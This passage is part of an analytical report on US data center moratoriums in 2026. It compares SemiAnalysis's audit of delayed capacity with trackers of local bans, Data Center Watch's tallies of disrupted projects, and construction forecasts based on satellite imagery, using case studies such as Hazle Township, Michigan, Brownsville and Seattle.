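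The total delay from NorthPoint's original target of January 31, 2026, is about 16 months, and the pause accounts for roughly a third of it. The other 11 months come from the refusal, the unsuccessful appeal, the special exception process and, for at least the first few weeks, the missing state permits. If the board needed only three months, the total delay would be about 13 months and the pause would account for 40 percent of it.

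A 2027 approval date does not prove that the pause delayed approval into that year, because in this example a six-month review would have done so anyway.

The pause may also have caused none of the delay. NorthPoint was asking the Commonwealth Court to overturn the ruling that sent it to the zoning board, and it may have preferred to wait for the answer before applying. If so, the lawsuit was already delaying the project, and Hazelnut should not be in the total by the audit's own test. But NorthPoint had pursued state permits during its first appeal, and it could have pursued a special exception during the second. It also says it has secured the power it needs from the local utility, PPL Electric, which would rule out another common cause of delay. SemiAnalysis' decision to count the project is defensible, though the pause was the smaller of the township's two interventions.

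While Hazle Township and NorthPoint were in court, Pennsylvania kept processing the company's permits and issued more than a dozen. Smith reports that state permits have had to wait for local approval since Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order in August 2026. The same 180-day pause could therefore delay an opening by more now than it would have in June.

### The other local delay

By the audit's figures, local moratoriums could have delayed at most one more project, which Tom's Hardware does not name. If Hazelnut accounted for half of the 1.5 gigawatts, the other project would be a campus of about 750 megawatts, and local newspapers would almost certainly have covered one that large.

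Crane Data Centers presented plans for a 300-megawatt campus to the zoning commission of Pierce Township, Ohio, on September 1, 2026. The site is 300 acres of wooded hillside across the street from a closed power station. The township has a moratorium until May 31, 2027, and its trustees have asked the zoning commission to draft a permanent prohibition, according to WCPO's *Pierce Township Trustees ask zoning commission to look into code changes*. The trustee who wrote the motion said that he wanted to keep out hyperscale facilities but did not object to the smaller data centers that hospitals and banks use.

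The moratorium covers the site and the use, and Crane has no approval that would protect its proposal. SemiAnalysis would count a delay only if Crane has secured the land and power needed to put the campus in the firm's near-term forecast. If the trustees get their prohibition, the project is more likely to be canceled than to open late.

### Michigan's 45 moratoriums

SemiAnalysis counts 45 moratoriums in Michigan but almost no exposed capacity, and Michigan Public counts at least 52 moratoriums. Michigan seems to be the best evidence that many moratoriums can have almost no effect.

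Michigan Public cites a count by The Gander, a local news site, of at least 30 AI-related data center projects built or in the works, so a lack of developers does not explain the result. Most of the moratoriums must have covered places without a project or come at the wrong time to delay one. Project Flex in Lyon Township, for example, was approved before the pause there. Craig Kreutzberg, a local organizer, welcomed the pause but was frustrated that it would not affect the one project he was fighting.

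The local moratorium did not delay the Google campus that SemiAnalysis cites, because the industrial land was already zoned for data processing. Tom's Hardware gives neither the town nor the size of the campus, so this is the hardest of SemiAnalysis's examples to check. Checking it would require the zoning map and the list of approvals that the moratorium freezes.

Still, the explanation fits how developers choose land in Michigan. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises municipalities there, told Michigan Public that technology companies favor rural farmland because it is relatively cheap. Farmland usually needs rezoning before anyone can build a data center on it, so a township's pause can stop a project there. Industrial land costs more but often already has the right zoning. Homier thinks industrial and previously developed sites are often more suitable. If the pauses push developers toward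 those sites, some townships may get roughly what they wanted without delaying much capacity.

A township can have zero exposed capacity even if its moratorium stopped a project, because a project no longer counts as planned once its developer withdraws it. In Howell Township, a developer withdrew after the pause began, so a later count would find no planned project there, just as it would in a township that no developer had ever considered. Distinguishing the two cases requires a list of the proposals that existed just before each pause began.

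### SpaceX and the land Brownsville gave up

SpaceX plans a $24 billion data center with its own gas-fired power plant near Starbase, the city around its launch site in South Texas. The 444-acre site used to be part of Brownsville, according to FOX 26 Houston's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed*. On August 29, 2026, Brownsville's commissioners voted unanimously to remove the land from the city, and in return SpaceX agreed to contribute up to $220 million to water and wastewater projects, according to FOX 7 Austin's *SpaceX pledges up to $220M for Brownsville water projects after land de-annexation*. Starbase later annexed the site.

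SemiAnalysis correctly said that the city's moratorium could not apply to the project because of the boundary change. But Brownsville did not yet have a moratorium when the firm's count ended in September. The city held its first hearing on September 1 and scheduled the pause to run from November 5, 2026, to February 3, 2027, according to Texas Border Business' *Brownsville City Commission’s Second Public Hearing Regarding Data Center Moratorium*. Until November, the moratorium would not have affected the site even without the boundary change.

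Removing the land from Brownsville may not have been enough to exempt it from the city's pause. The pause also covers Brownsville's extraterritorial jurisdiction, the unincorporated land around a Texas city where the city can regulate some development. Land that leaves the city limits can end up in that area. Starbase's annexation exempted the site from the pause by putting it inside another city. Changing the city limits could not lift the state's separate freeze on permits.

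SpaceX may have paid $220 million to avoid a moratorium, but it did not say at the time why it wanted the land removed. The commissioners voted three days before their first moratorium hearing, and the city had been working on data center rules since July. SpaceX might also have preferred a friendlier city for other reasons, including taxes and building permits. The payment was less than 1 percent of the project's cost, but most developers couldn't make the same move at any price, because they have no neighboring city in which their own employees hold office.

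The pause doesn't seem to have delayed anyone else in Brownsville either. The city began writing rules after an unidentified company asked for a special use permit to turn a former Walmart, later a Southwest Key facility, into a data center. The company withdrew its application in July, according to KRGV's *Data center application withdrawn as Brownsville works on new policy*. When the pause took effect, the city attorney said no applications were pending, Tamez-Robledo reports in *Brownsville moratorium on ‘high-intensity data processing facilities’ now in effect*. The mayor plans to extend the pause to the full 180 days that state law allows, and a city task force may recommend a ban.

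SpaceX has since run into local opposition over a tax break. On November 17, Cameron County's commissioners voted 3-2 against scheduling a hearing on a ten-year exemption from county property taxes. SpaceX had said that without the exemption it would redirect investment to sites outside the county, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas County Kills SpaceX Tax Break As Musk’s Lone Star Welcome Wears* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Brownsville Herald. The company may only have been bargaining. Starbase will consider its own tax break on December 9, and two of the three commissioners deciding on it work for SpaceX. If the data center does move, it won't be counted among projects affected by moratoriums, because the cause will be a tax vote.

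### Seattle's five proposals

In April 2026 the public learned that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned utility, about five large data centers. Together the centers could have drawn up to 369 megawatts, about a third of what the city uses on an average day. The city council later voted 9-0 for a one-year moratorium on data centers above roughly 20 megawatts, which it can extend by six months, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash*. People often describe the moratorium as blocking all five proposals.

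Two of the four companies had already dropped their plans when three council members announced their plan for a moratorium. One, which the utility did not name, canceled within a week of the first news reports. The Spokesman-Review's *2 data center developers pull Seattle plans amid opposition, talk of ban* reports that the other, Sabey, withdrew a request for 68 megawatts at its existing campus in Tukwila. Equinix and Prologis still had three proposals totaling 249 megawatts. Subtracting these amounts from the original total puts the unnamed company's project at about 52 megawatts. Tukwila is a separate city that buys power from Seattle's utility, so a land-use pause in Seattle might not have applied to Sabey's campus even if the company had kept its request.

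None of the companies behind the remaining proposals had formally requested service or committed to build, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Considers 365-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The utility was also drafting terms that would probably require large data centers to find their own power, which could have slowed them even without a moratorium.

Seattle is therefore consistent with the audit's finding, since SemiAnalysis excludes proposals this early from its near-term forecast. Even adding all 369 megawatts would raise the audit's total only from 2.3 to about 2.7 gigawatts.

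The fit depends on those rules, however, and a Seattle resident could reasonably say that public pressure stopped two data centers before the council voted. The more than 54,000 messages sent to the city's elected officials may have mattered more than the ordinance. Sabey said it knew about the debate but blamed design constraints, and an outsider can't tell how much the prospect of a moratorium also contributed.

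### From a few sites to a national rate

Site records are most useful for establishing the order of events. A township's minutes give the date of a pause, a permit file gives the date of an approval, and comparing the two often shows whether the pause could have delayed the project. Project Flex and the Bethlehem plans are clear cases. Hazelnut is less clear because the answer depends on when NorthPoint would have applied if the township had done nothing, and no public document gives that date.

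The same records are a poor guide to how often moratoriums cause delays. SemiAnalysis chose its sites to illustrate an argument, and newspapers cover the townships where hundreds of people fill a school auditorium. A developer who quietly waits out a six-month pause in a rural county gets no coverage. The table also has only seven entries, which were not chosen at random, while the country has more than 300 local moratoriums.

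A random sample of about 60 projects would be large enough to be useful. If moratoriums had delayed 5 percent of the projects in restricted areas, the chance of finding no delays among 60 drawn at random would be about 4.6 percent (0.95 to the 60th power). Finding none would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. That rate would count projects rather than gigawatts, and a single delayed campus the size of Hazelnut could have more capacity than dozens of small ones that opened on time.

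## Counts of bans and of blocked projects

Most headlines about the backlash rely on one of two kinds of total. Trackers of restrictions count local laws, with totals ranging from a few dozen to more than 400. Tallies of disrupted projects count data centers that met any sort of local resistance, and the best-known total is about 120 for the first half of 2026. SemiAnalysis' count of three delayed projects is much lower, mainly because SemiAnalysis asked a different question, although a few of the published claims are incompatible.

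### What the trackers of restrictions count

The best documented tracker is the dataset behind *Moratorium Nation*. In its April 2026 version, Bommarito listed 222 local measures in 30 states, drawn from about 4,400 ordinances, minutes and news articles that AI agents helped collect. Of these measures, 148 were in force, 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. The dataset also includes pauses on solar and wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. About five in six of the moratorium texts concerned data centers. If the same share applied to the measures in force, there were about 123 active data center moratoriums that month, little more than half of the 222 measures listed.

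*Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*, from the newsletter Interconnected, reports 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 by August. The counts come from a public dashboard that the newsletter's author built with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. On June 30, Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported a cumulative count of more than 300 temporary and permanent measures since 2023, the same total that The Information uses in its title.

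| Tracker | Date | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April 2026 | 222 | Local pauses on data centers and four other land uses, including proposals and lapsed measures |
| Interconnected | April 2026 | 55 | Active data center moratoriums |
| Count reported by Chang | June 2026 | More than 300 | Temporary and permanent measures since 2023 |
| Interconnected | August 2026 | 183 | Active moratoriums, with statewide pauses in New York and Texas |
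| McGuireWoods | August 2026 | More than 100 | Local governments with bans or restrictions |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2026 | More than 400 | Local measures in 17 states, of which more than 300 were enacted |

These methods can produce different counts for the same county. Suppose a commissioner proposes a moratorium in March, the board adopts it in April for 90 days and extends it in July, and the county replaces it with a permanent zoning rule in October. In March, only a tracker that includes proposals would list the county. In August, a list of active moratoriums would count it once, while a list that records each ordinance separately might count it twice. By November, the county would no longer be on the list of active moratoriums, although building a data center there might be harder than it was during the moratorium.

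Keeping the status of each measure up to date is difficult. *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), a part of Bommarito's dataset, marks Bruce Township's measure as "pending" in one field and "active" in another, and gives no adoption date. Clark Township's one-year pause, adopted on June 24, 2025, was active in the April version but would have lapsed two months later without an extension. Of the 222 rows, one covers other reported moratoriums in Michigan and another covers proposed or rejected pauses in Maryland, rather than a single place. Bommarito checked the map coordinates 89 times and confirmed no errors, but it is harder to check whether a pause is still in force than to check a township's location.

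Some of the totals are consistent once the definitions are clear. Excluding the 24 pending measures from Bommarito's 222 leaves 198 that local governments had adopted at some point, of which about 165 would concern data centers. Davis and Olson charted a later version of the same data, which has 173 new moratoriums in June. Adding those to the 165 gives about 338, without counting any from May, which agrees with the report of more than 300 at the end of June.

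The dashboard's counts are harder to reconcile with the others. Few pauses last less than two months, so nearly all of the 173 from June should still have been running in early August. Adding only half of the 123 that were active in April gives about 230, well above the dashboard's 183. The April counts also differ, with 55 on the dashboard and about 123 in Bommarito's data. Interconnected either missed many moratoriums or used a narrower definition. According to *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag*, a post about the dashboard, Kansas and Indiana had the most active moratoriums in April. By September SemiAnalysis counted 45 in Michigan, so either most Michigan townships acted after April or Interconnected had missed them.

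These disagreements barely affect the audit. By SemiAnalysis' figures, at most two local moratoriums delayed a project, which is about 1 percent of the total if there were 183 and less than 1 percent if there were 300.

The number of states could matter more. SemiAnalysis followed measures in 17 states, while Aton reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. The audit may be missing some moratoriums, but probably not many, because 13 states accounted for more than four-fifths of the measures in Bommarito's April data. SemiAnalysis also follows large projects everywhere, so its analysts had some chance of noticing a missing permit in a state whose moratoriums they were not tracking.

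### Moratoriums adopted before anyone proposed a data center

Many of the restrictions had no project to delay. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments that acted before a developer had applied or publicly shown interest. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal when it adopted a six-month moratorium on August 3, 2026, but developers had approached neighboring communities. A week later, Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031. Officials cited the limited local water supply and were not reviewing a specific project. On June 30, Santa Fe County paused construction for 18 months in what Data Center Watch calls New Mexico's first preemptive moratorium.

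Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on June 16 in response to Google's proposal for a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. A Wisconsin city has no say over land in Minnesota, so the moratorium could not have delayed that project. On August 10, the city council of Jefferson, Texas, passed a resolution that opposes data center development but freezes no permits. A tracker with a loose definition of a ban could easily count it alongside Harpersville's moratorium.

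Data Center Watch gives these cases as examples and doesn't estimate how common they are. Such cases may be typical in Michigan, where the moratoriums covered almost no planned capacity. For example, Bommarito's data lists the cause of Bruce Township's measure as a wave of data center development across southeastern Michigan rather than any proposal in the township.

A moratorium can still help these towns. A local government is in its strongest legal position before a developer arrives, because nobody has vested rights yet. Harpersville can write whatever rules state law allows, and they will apply to the first developer to arrive. SemiAnalysis is right to record no delay in such a town, though officials there may also be right to think the moratorium worked.

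The Arkansas measure differs because of its length. A developer can wait out six months, often while waiting for the utility anyway, but few would hold an option on land for more than four years. If someone wanted to build in Independence County, they would probably give up without the project ever appearing in a tally.

### The ballot measures of November 3

Voters added another kind of restriction after SemiAnalysis finished its count. Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures on data centers that had advanced in the 2026 election cycle by September 24, and 10 that had failed to advance. The measures covered zoning, energy and water use, noise limits, financial guarantees tied to tax breaks, and whether voters should have to approve new projects.

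CNBC later counted 41 local measures in 10 states on the November 3 ballot, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Late additions and different definitions may each explain some of the gap between 17 and 41.

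Adding these results to the 300 moratoriums would mix laws that work differently. Much of the capacity in restricted areas avoided delay because the pause was due to end before the developer needed the frozen approval. Developers cannot wait out a town's permanent requirement for a public vote on every new data center. A few dozen permanent rules could therefore matter more than many more six-month pauses, if they cover land developers want. None of these permanent rules can have delayed a project in the September audit.

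Councils also kept adopting ordinary pauses. On November 4, Oregon City, Oregon, stopped accepting applications for data centers and battery storage in five industrial and mixed-use zones for 120 days, according to *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов*, a Russian-language article in The Insider. No data center applications were pending there. The 180-day pauses from the June rush were expiring in December. If a quarter of June's 173 moratoriums were that short, as in Bommarito's collection, about 43 would lapse by the new year unless officials extended them.

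According to the same article, an independent review commissioned by Colorado Springs officials identified 14 possible measures for regulating data centers and noted that almost no national data exists on what the different approaches achieve. Trackers of restrictions can't supply that data because they record what a council adopted but rarely what happened to a project afterward.

### Tallies of disrupted projects

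Data Center Watch, an initiative of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to large data centers. Miquel Vila, a political risk analyst at the company, maintains it. It tries to total the number and value of the projects that opponents have helped to block or delay. The initiative's first report looked for projects whose permitting or regulatory trouble came mainly from organized activist groups.

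| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | No comparable count | $64 billion | Not calculated |
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives those for early 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives those for the spring. The first two periods overlap by three months, so their values can't be added. The two quarters of 2026 add up to about 120 projects and $198 billion. That total may count some projects twice, because a lawsuit can delay a project in February and a council can refuse the same project in May.

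Project Hazelnut could also be counted in more than one period. Hazle Township's November 2025 refusal would belong in the 2025 total, and its June 2026 pause in the spring total.

From the first quarter to the second, the number of disrupted projects fell by 40 percent and their value by almost half, while the monthly number of new moratoriums rose to its peak. If moratoriums caused most of the disruption, one would expect the two to rise together. The comparison is crude, since the surge in moratoriums came in the last month of the second quarter and its effects may appear only in later figures. But it suggests that something else disrupted most of the 75 projects counted in the first quarter.

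In explaining the record winter, Data Center Watch puts more weight on organized residents. It says that communities had absorbed "an opposition playbook", that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled since the end of 2025, and that state legislatures had added to the uncertainty. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, which are separate from the 300 local moratoriums.

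Like SemiAnalysis, Data Center Watch sells its reports. It publishes the totals for free but charges for the in-depth report with data on each project. Customers worried about political risk have more reason to buy when the risk looks large, so Data Center Watch may have an incentive to overstate it, the opposite of any incentive SemiAnalysis may have. The more practical problem is that outsiders can't easily sort the 120 entries by cause.

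A tally like this should also be compared with the total number of projects. In October 2026, Davis and Olson mapped 720 US data center sites from the directory Data Center Map, 539 planned and 181 under construction. If opponents had removed all 120 projects from the map, the original total would have been 840, and about one project in seven would have been lost. If all 120 were delayed but still on the map, the share would be one in six. These fractions are rough because the two sources may define a project differently, but they are still much larger than the share in the audit. If one project in seven runs into serious local trouble, the industry has a problem regardless of what happens to its total capacity.

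Counts of cancellations are smaller. Fortune reports 6 canceled projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Sightline Climate's database had only 9 in February 2026, according to Axios, and the firm said most affected projects were facing delays. Sightline's total is lower than Fortune's count for 2025 alone, probably because Sightline follows fewer projects or adds them only once they are well advanced, which would leave out earlier cancellations.

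### A campus abandoned without a moratorium

In early July 2026, the data center developer Quality Technology Services (QTS) abandoned a 2,100-acre project near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia. According to S&P Global, local protests and legal challenges ended the plan, which had been in progress for years.

A moratorium can't have been responsible, because Virginia's local governments have no power to impose one. If SemiAnalysis had expected the campus to open in a particular year, its forecast for that year would fall, but the audit's total would stay at 2.3 gigawatts. Data Center Watch counts disruption by any local opposition, so the campus clearly qualifies. It would count as blocked in the third quarter of 2026, so it can't be among the blocked projects in the total of 120, but the earlier lawsuits could have put it among the delayed ones.

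Residents near the battlefield had no moratorium, but they used protests and lawsuits to stop one of the larger projects in the country's largest data center market. Dozens of Michigan townships adopted moratoriums that affected no planned capacity. A list of moratoriums in either state is therefore a poor measure of how much opponents achieved.

Similarly, a broad tally could reasonably include the two Seattle proposals that companies dropped before the city council voted, but the audit could not.

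The first Data Center Watch report's estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects comes from research that ended in March 2025, when few places had moratoriums. Local governments adopted only 8 in June 2025, and Chang reports that the vast majority of the 300 date from 2026. McGuireWoods wrote in August 2026 that more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, "blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion in projects". Most of those restrictions did not exist when the projects ran into trouble, so they can't have caused it.

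In its first report, Data Center Watch warned that attributing delays "exclusively" to political risk and local opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape". It listed utility capacity, infrastructure, economic incentives and market conditions among the other influences, and said that each project needs its own assessment. Data Center Watch therefore does not claim that opposition was the only cause of the delays in its total, and moratoriums are just one form of opposition.

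### The stage a project has reached

A developer that loses a rezoning vote may have little more than an option on the land. A tally of opposition still includes the project because the hearing was public and the announcement stated the project's cost.

Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that SemiAnalysis leaves most projects at such an early stage out of its near-term forecast. Many of the 120 disrupted projects may never have been in its forecast for 2027, in which case losing them would not change it.

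This suggests that the tallies overstate the loss, because some of the projects would have failed anyway for lack of power or money, but also that the audit covers too early a period to capture the effect. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028. Rezoning refusals in 2026 would reduce capacity from 2028 onward, so their effect would not show up in the comparison with 38 gigawatts in 2027. The size of that effect depends on how many of the refused projects were serious, and neither organization has published an estimate.

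### Converting dollars into gigawatts

Data Center Watch reports in dollars and SemiAnalysis reports in gigawatts. Converting between them is hard because the announced cost per gigawatt depends on what the developer includes. Some announced costs cover the land, buildings and electrical equipment, while others also cover the computers, which cost several times as much.

For illustration, assume a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $12 billion without computers and $50 billion with them. Then $198 billion of disrupted projects would be 16.5 gigawatts at the lower price and about 4 at the higher. The first figure is seven times the audit's total, and the second is less than twice that total. A reader can't tell which is closer to the real capacity without knowing how developers priced each project.

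At the same prices, the audit's 2.3 gigawatts would be worth about $28 billion without computers, or 14 percent of the $198 billion in Data Center Watch's tally, and $115 billion with them, or 58 percent. So moratoriums could account for a fair share of the tally's value, and that wouldn't contradict SemiAnalysis. The periods also differ. The tally covers only the first half of the year, and New York's pause began on July 14, so the tally can't include any delay that the pause caused.

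Dollar totals also depend heavily on a few very large projects. Davis and Olson put the cost of Project Jupiter, the delayed Oracle campus in New Mexico, at $165 billion and name local opposition as one cause of its delays. That is more than Data Center Watch's total for either of the first two quarters of 2026 or for all of 2025, so Data Center Watch must have left the project out of those totals or given it a much lower value. At full price, it would have raised the total for the first half of 2026 from $198 billion to $363 billion. Although critics say the tallies are inflated, they may also omit large delays with several causes.

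### "Blocked", "delayed" and "on hold"

Journalists described the second quarter's $68 billion worth of projects in four ways. TechSpot called them "blocked or delayed", as Data Center Watch does. Going by the titles in Data Center Watch's list of press coverage, Bloomberg's headline called them "disrupted" and the Los Angeles Times' put them "on hold". Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, used only "blocked" in its headline, so a reader would think that opponents had stopped all 45 projects.

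Totals of blocked or delayed projects can mislead, because a large part of each probably consists of projects that developers still hope to build. Fortune counted more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, a little over a quarter of Data Center Watch's 75 blocked or delayed projects. In 2025 the share was about half, 25 out of 48. These shares are approximate because the two series may not come from the same source.

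A refusal can also be temporary. Fortune describes a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, where construction began weeks after residents voted against the project. A researcher counting between the vote and the start of construction could have recorded the $16 billion as blocked. A quarterly total doesn't show how many of its blocked projects later went ahead, so a careful count would have to revise earlier quarters as projects resume.

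The tally also treats a three-month delay and a permanent loss alike, while the audit may miss some permanent losses altogether.

### Which claims conflict

Moratoriums could have delayed only three projects even if opponents have blocked or delayed about 120, because the first count covers only moratoriums and mostly advanced projects, while the second covers every kind of opposition to projects at any stage. The Information's title says the bans are "threatening" the boom, which describes a risk and is compatible with little delay so far.

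McGuireWoods' sentence conflicts with the evidence because the laws it describes mostly came after the losses it attributes to them. Headlines that shorten "blocked or delayed" to "blocked" also conflict with the evidence. Interconnected and Bommarito can't both have a complete count of active moratoriums if they use the same definition.

Local opposition has stopped or seriously delayed more than three projects, although some readers have taken the audit to mean that it has affected only three. Even if nine out of ten entries in Data Center Watch's tally for the first half of 2026 were errors or trivial delays, 12 projects would remain. That count would still exclude the QTS campus in Virginia, which QTS abandoned in July.

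It is unclear whether moratoriums caused more of the 120 disruptions than SemiAnalysis found. Someone with both paid datasets could find out by matching the projects, checking which ones were in the firm's forecast before the trouble began, and reading each project's permit file. A dozen large campuses that had land and power and were then delayed a year by a local moratorium would be enough to overturn the audit. If the matched projects were mostly farmland rezonings that failed at the first hearing, SemiAnalysis' figure would stand, and the 120 would mainly reflect how many places developers had tried.

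## Construction forecasts and satellite images: is the buildout slowing at all?

To support its audit, SemiAnalysis said its forecast of new US capacity "barely moved" in the year when moratoriums spread. Other firms reported for much of 2026 that data centers were badly behind schedule. The reports conflict less than they seem to, because the firms started from different lists of planned projects.

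### The estimate that up to half of 2026 would be late

In February 2026 Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due to open that year would be late. According to Latitude Media, the firm counted 140 projects worldwide, with a total capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and developers had not disclosed how they would get power for a quarter of the projects. At the usual pace of construction, a project that had not started by late February was unlikely to open by December.

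Sightline's forecast was milder than those numbers suggest. The unstarted 11 gigawatts made up 69 percent of the total, so the firm must have expected some of them to open on time. The range that alarmed investors implies that between 8 and 11 gigawatts would open in 2026, at least a third more than the nearly 6 gigawatts that opened in 2025. Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the report, told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025's record.

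Sightline's estimate became more alarming as other outlets repeated it. On April 1 Bloomberg published the company's US figures, about 12 gigawatts due in 2026, of which 5 were under construction, in an article about Chinese electrical parts. Other outlets soon ran headlines such as TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, although Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. TechRadar gave the planned capacity as 12 to 16 gigawatts, mixing the US figure with the global one.

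In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same estimate from a firm called Currence. Its figures match Sightline's from February, with 16 gigawatts due, 5 gigawatts under construction and 777 projects in the database. It is almost certainly the same estimate under another name, so it isn't independent support. The construction figure was also five months old by July.

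### SemiAnalysis' reply

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had hardly changed in six months, moving by about 1 percent for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5 percent for colocation, the data centers that developers build and lease out. They also said Sightline had missed most of the construction. They estimated from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction on their own sites.

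SemiAnalysis also objected that much of the "late" capacity had never had a realistic date. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus, Data City, with 300 megawatts to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis found no physical progress in satellite images and little on the company's website beyond a contact button. Another developer, Cloudburst, is making progress in San Marcos, Texas, but it planned only 50 megawatts for 2026, while some public databases list the site's full 1.2 gigawatts for that year.

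Sightline's sample makes this objection plausible. Its database covers projects larger than 50 megawatts that developers announced after the start of 2024. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that going from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years, so many of the data centers opening in 2026 would have started too early to be included. A sample of recent announcements with 2026 opening dates will include many hasty promises. Wang herself said that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies.

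Experienced developers also run late. QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024. According to Latitude Media, about a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026, although the company had committed to opening it by the end of 2025.

Jefferies is one of two banks whose estimates resemble Sightline's. It found that developers had started only 12 of the 24 gigawatts planned in the United States for 2026, and about a fifth of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, according to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026). Jefferies blamed zoning, permits, energy supply and double counting in the plans. Its figure of 12 gigawatts under construction is more than twice Sightline's, which supports SemiAnalysis' complaint about missing sites.

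The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialize in the near term. The estimate is hard to test without knowing which plans the bank included and how long the near term is. A white paper described in Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a similar figure and calls the inflated part of the announcements "bragawatts".

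All these estimates discount what developers announce, often by about half. SemiAnalysis applies its discount before it publishes a forecast, by leaving most early-stage projects out of the near-term years. Half of planned capacity could therefore be late without SemiAnalysis having to change its forecast.

Forecasters disagree mainly about how much will get built. Rystad Energy expects the United States to add 121 gigawatts from 2027 through 2030, out of 300 that developers have announced. SemiAnalysis expects about 100 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 alone. In July, Synergy Research put the US pipeline at about 45 gigawatts of IT capacity, according to *Synergy*, a Ukrainian report from Компьютерное Обозрение. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap this large. SemiAnalysis's forecast has been steady and is among the highest.

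### What satellite images can settle

Analysts can check developers' claims against satellite images, which show when a contractor clears the land, pours foundations, puts up steel and closes the roof. They can also roughly estimate capacity from the cooling equipment on the roof. At a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius, SemiAnalysis saw only the first batch of chillers, enough for 25 megawatts, arrive in September 2025, while an executive was saying the full 50-megawatt building was nearly ready. The second batch was still being installed that December.

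SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of energy projects, rates construction on a scale of 0 to 7 and flies drones with thermal cameras over some sites, according to its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*. In April 2026 the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that about 40 percent of US projects due that year would be more than three months late. One was a ten-building, 1.4-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots but signs of building on only one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Oracle and OpenAI said their sites were on schedule.

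By August, SynMax saw activity on the ground for 90 percent of the capacity due in 2026. SynMax's *Placing the Bust*, a teaser for a paper it sells, reports no cleared land for 39 percent of the capacity due in 2027, or about 14 gigawatts. Those figures imply that about 36 gigawatts were due in 2027 and that developers had cleared land for about 22.

The table compares these figures with the others for the United States. Sightline's 2027 figures come from Dir.bg's *Почти половината нови центрове за данни в САЩ са пред отлагане или отмяна*, a Bulgarian account of Bloomberg's article. The Dir.bg article says developers were building a third of the capacity due in 2026, slightly less than the 5 gigawatts SemiAnalysis quotes.

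| Firm | Date of estimate | Due in 2026 | Started | Due in 2027 | Started | What counts as started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | Spring 2026 | 12 GW | 4 to 5 GW | 21.5 GW | 6.3 GW | Construction |
| Jefferies | June 2026 | 24 GW | 12 GW | No separate figure | About 20% of 2027 and 2028 combined | Construction |
| SynMax | August 2026 | No total given | 90% | About 36 GW | About 22 GW | Cleared land |
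| SemiAnalysis | September 2026 | Under 19 GW | No figure given | 38 GW | 22 GW | Buildings going up |

SynMax and SemiAnalysis both expect developers to attempt 36 to 38 gigawatts in 2027, and both count about 22 of those as clearly real. The match is partly luck, because one counts cleared land and the other counts buildings going up, which is a much later stage. They disagree about the remaining 14 to 16 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis says most of this capacity has secured financing and that site work is under way, while SynMax saw bare or untouched land in August and doubts that capacity without cleared ground by late 2026 can run in 2027.

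Some developers build fast enough to prove SynMax wrong. SpaceX took about five months to build one addition to its Colossus 2 complex and is aiming for four months on another, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. Other developers usually aim for 8 to 12 months, the article says. A developer that breaks ground in January 2027 and takes ten months would open in November. But that schedule leaves almost no time for delays such as a late transformer, so the 38-gigawatt forecast looks more like an estimate that assumes most things go well than a cautious middle one.

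A satellite image of a finished building doesn't show whether the data center is operating. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers in Silicon Valley stand empty, awaiting power* (2025), Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a data center in Santa Clara, California. Six years later, it was still an empty shell because the city's utility could not supply enough electricity. The utility expects to finish its upgrades in 2028. The building would have looked complete in a satellite image. Heat from the roof or records of power use would have been better evidence of whether it was operating.

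### What else sets the schedule
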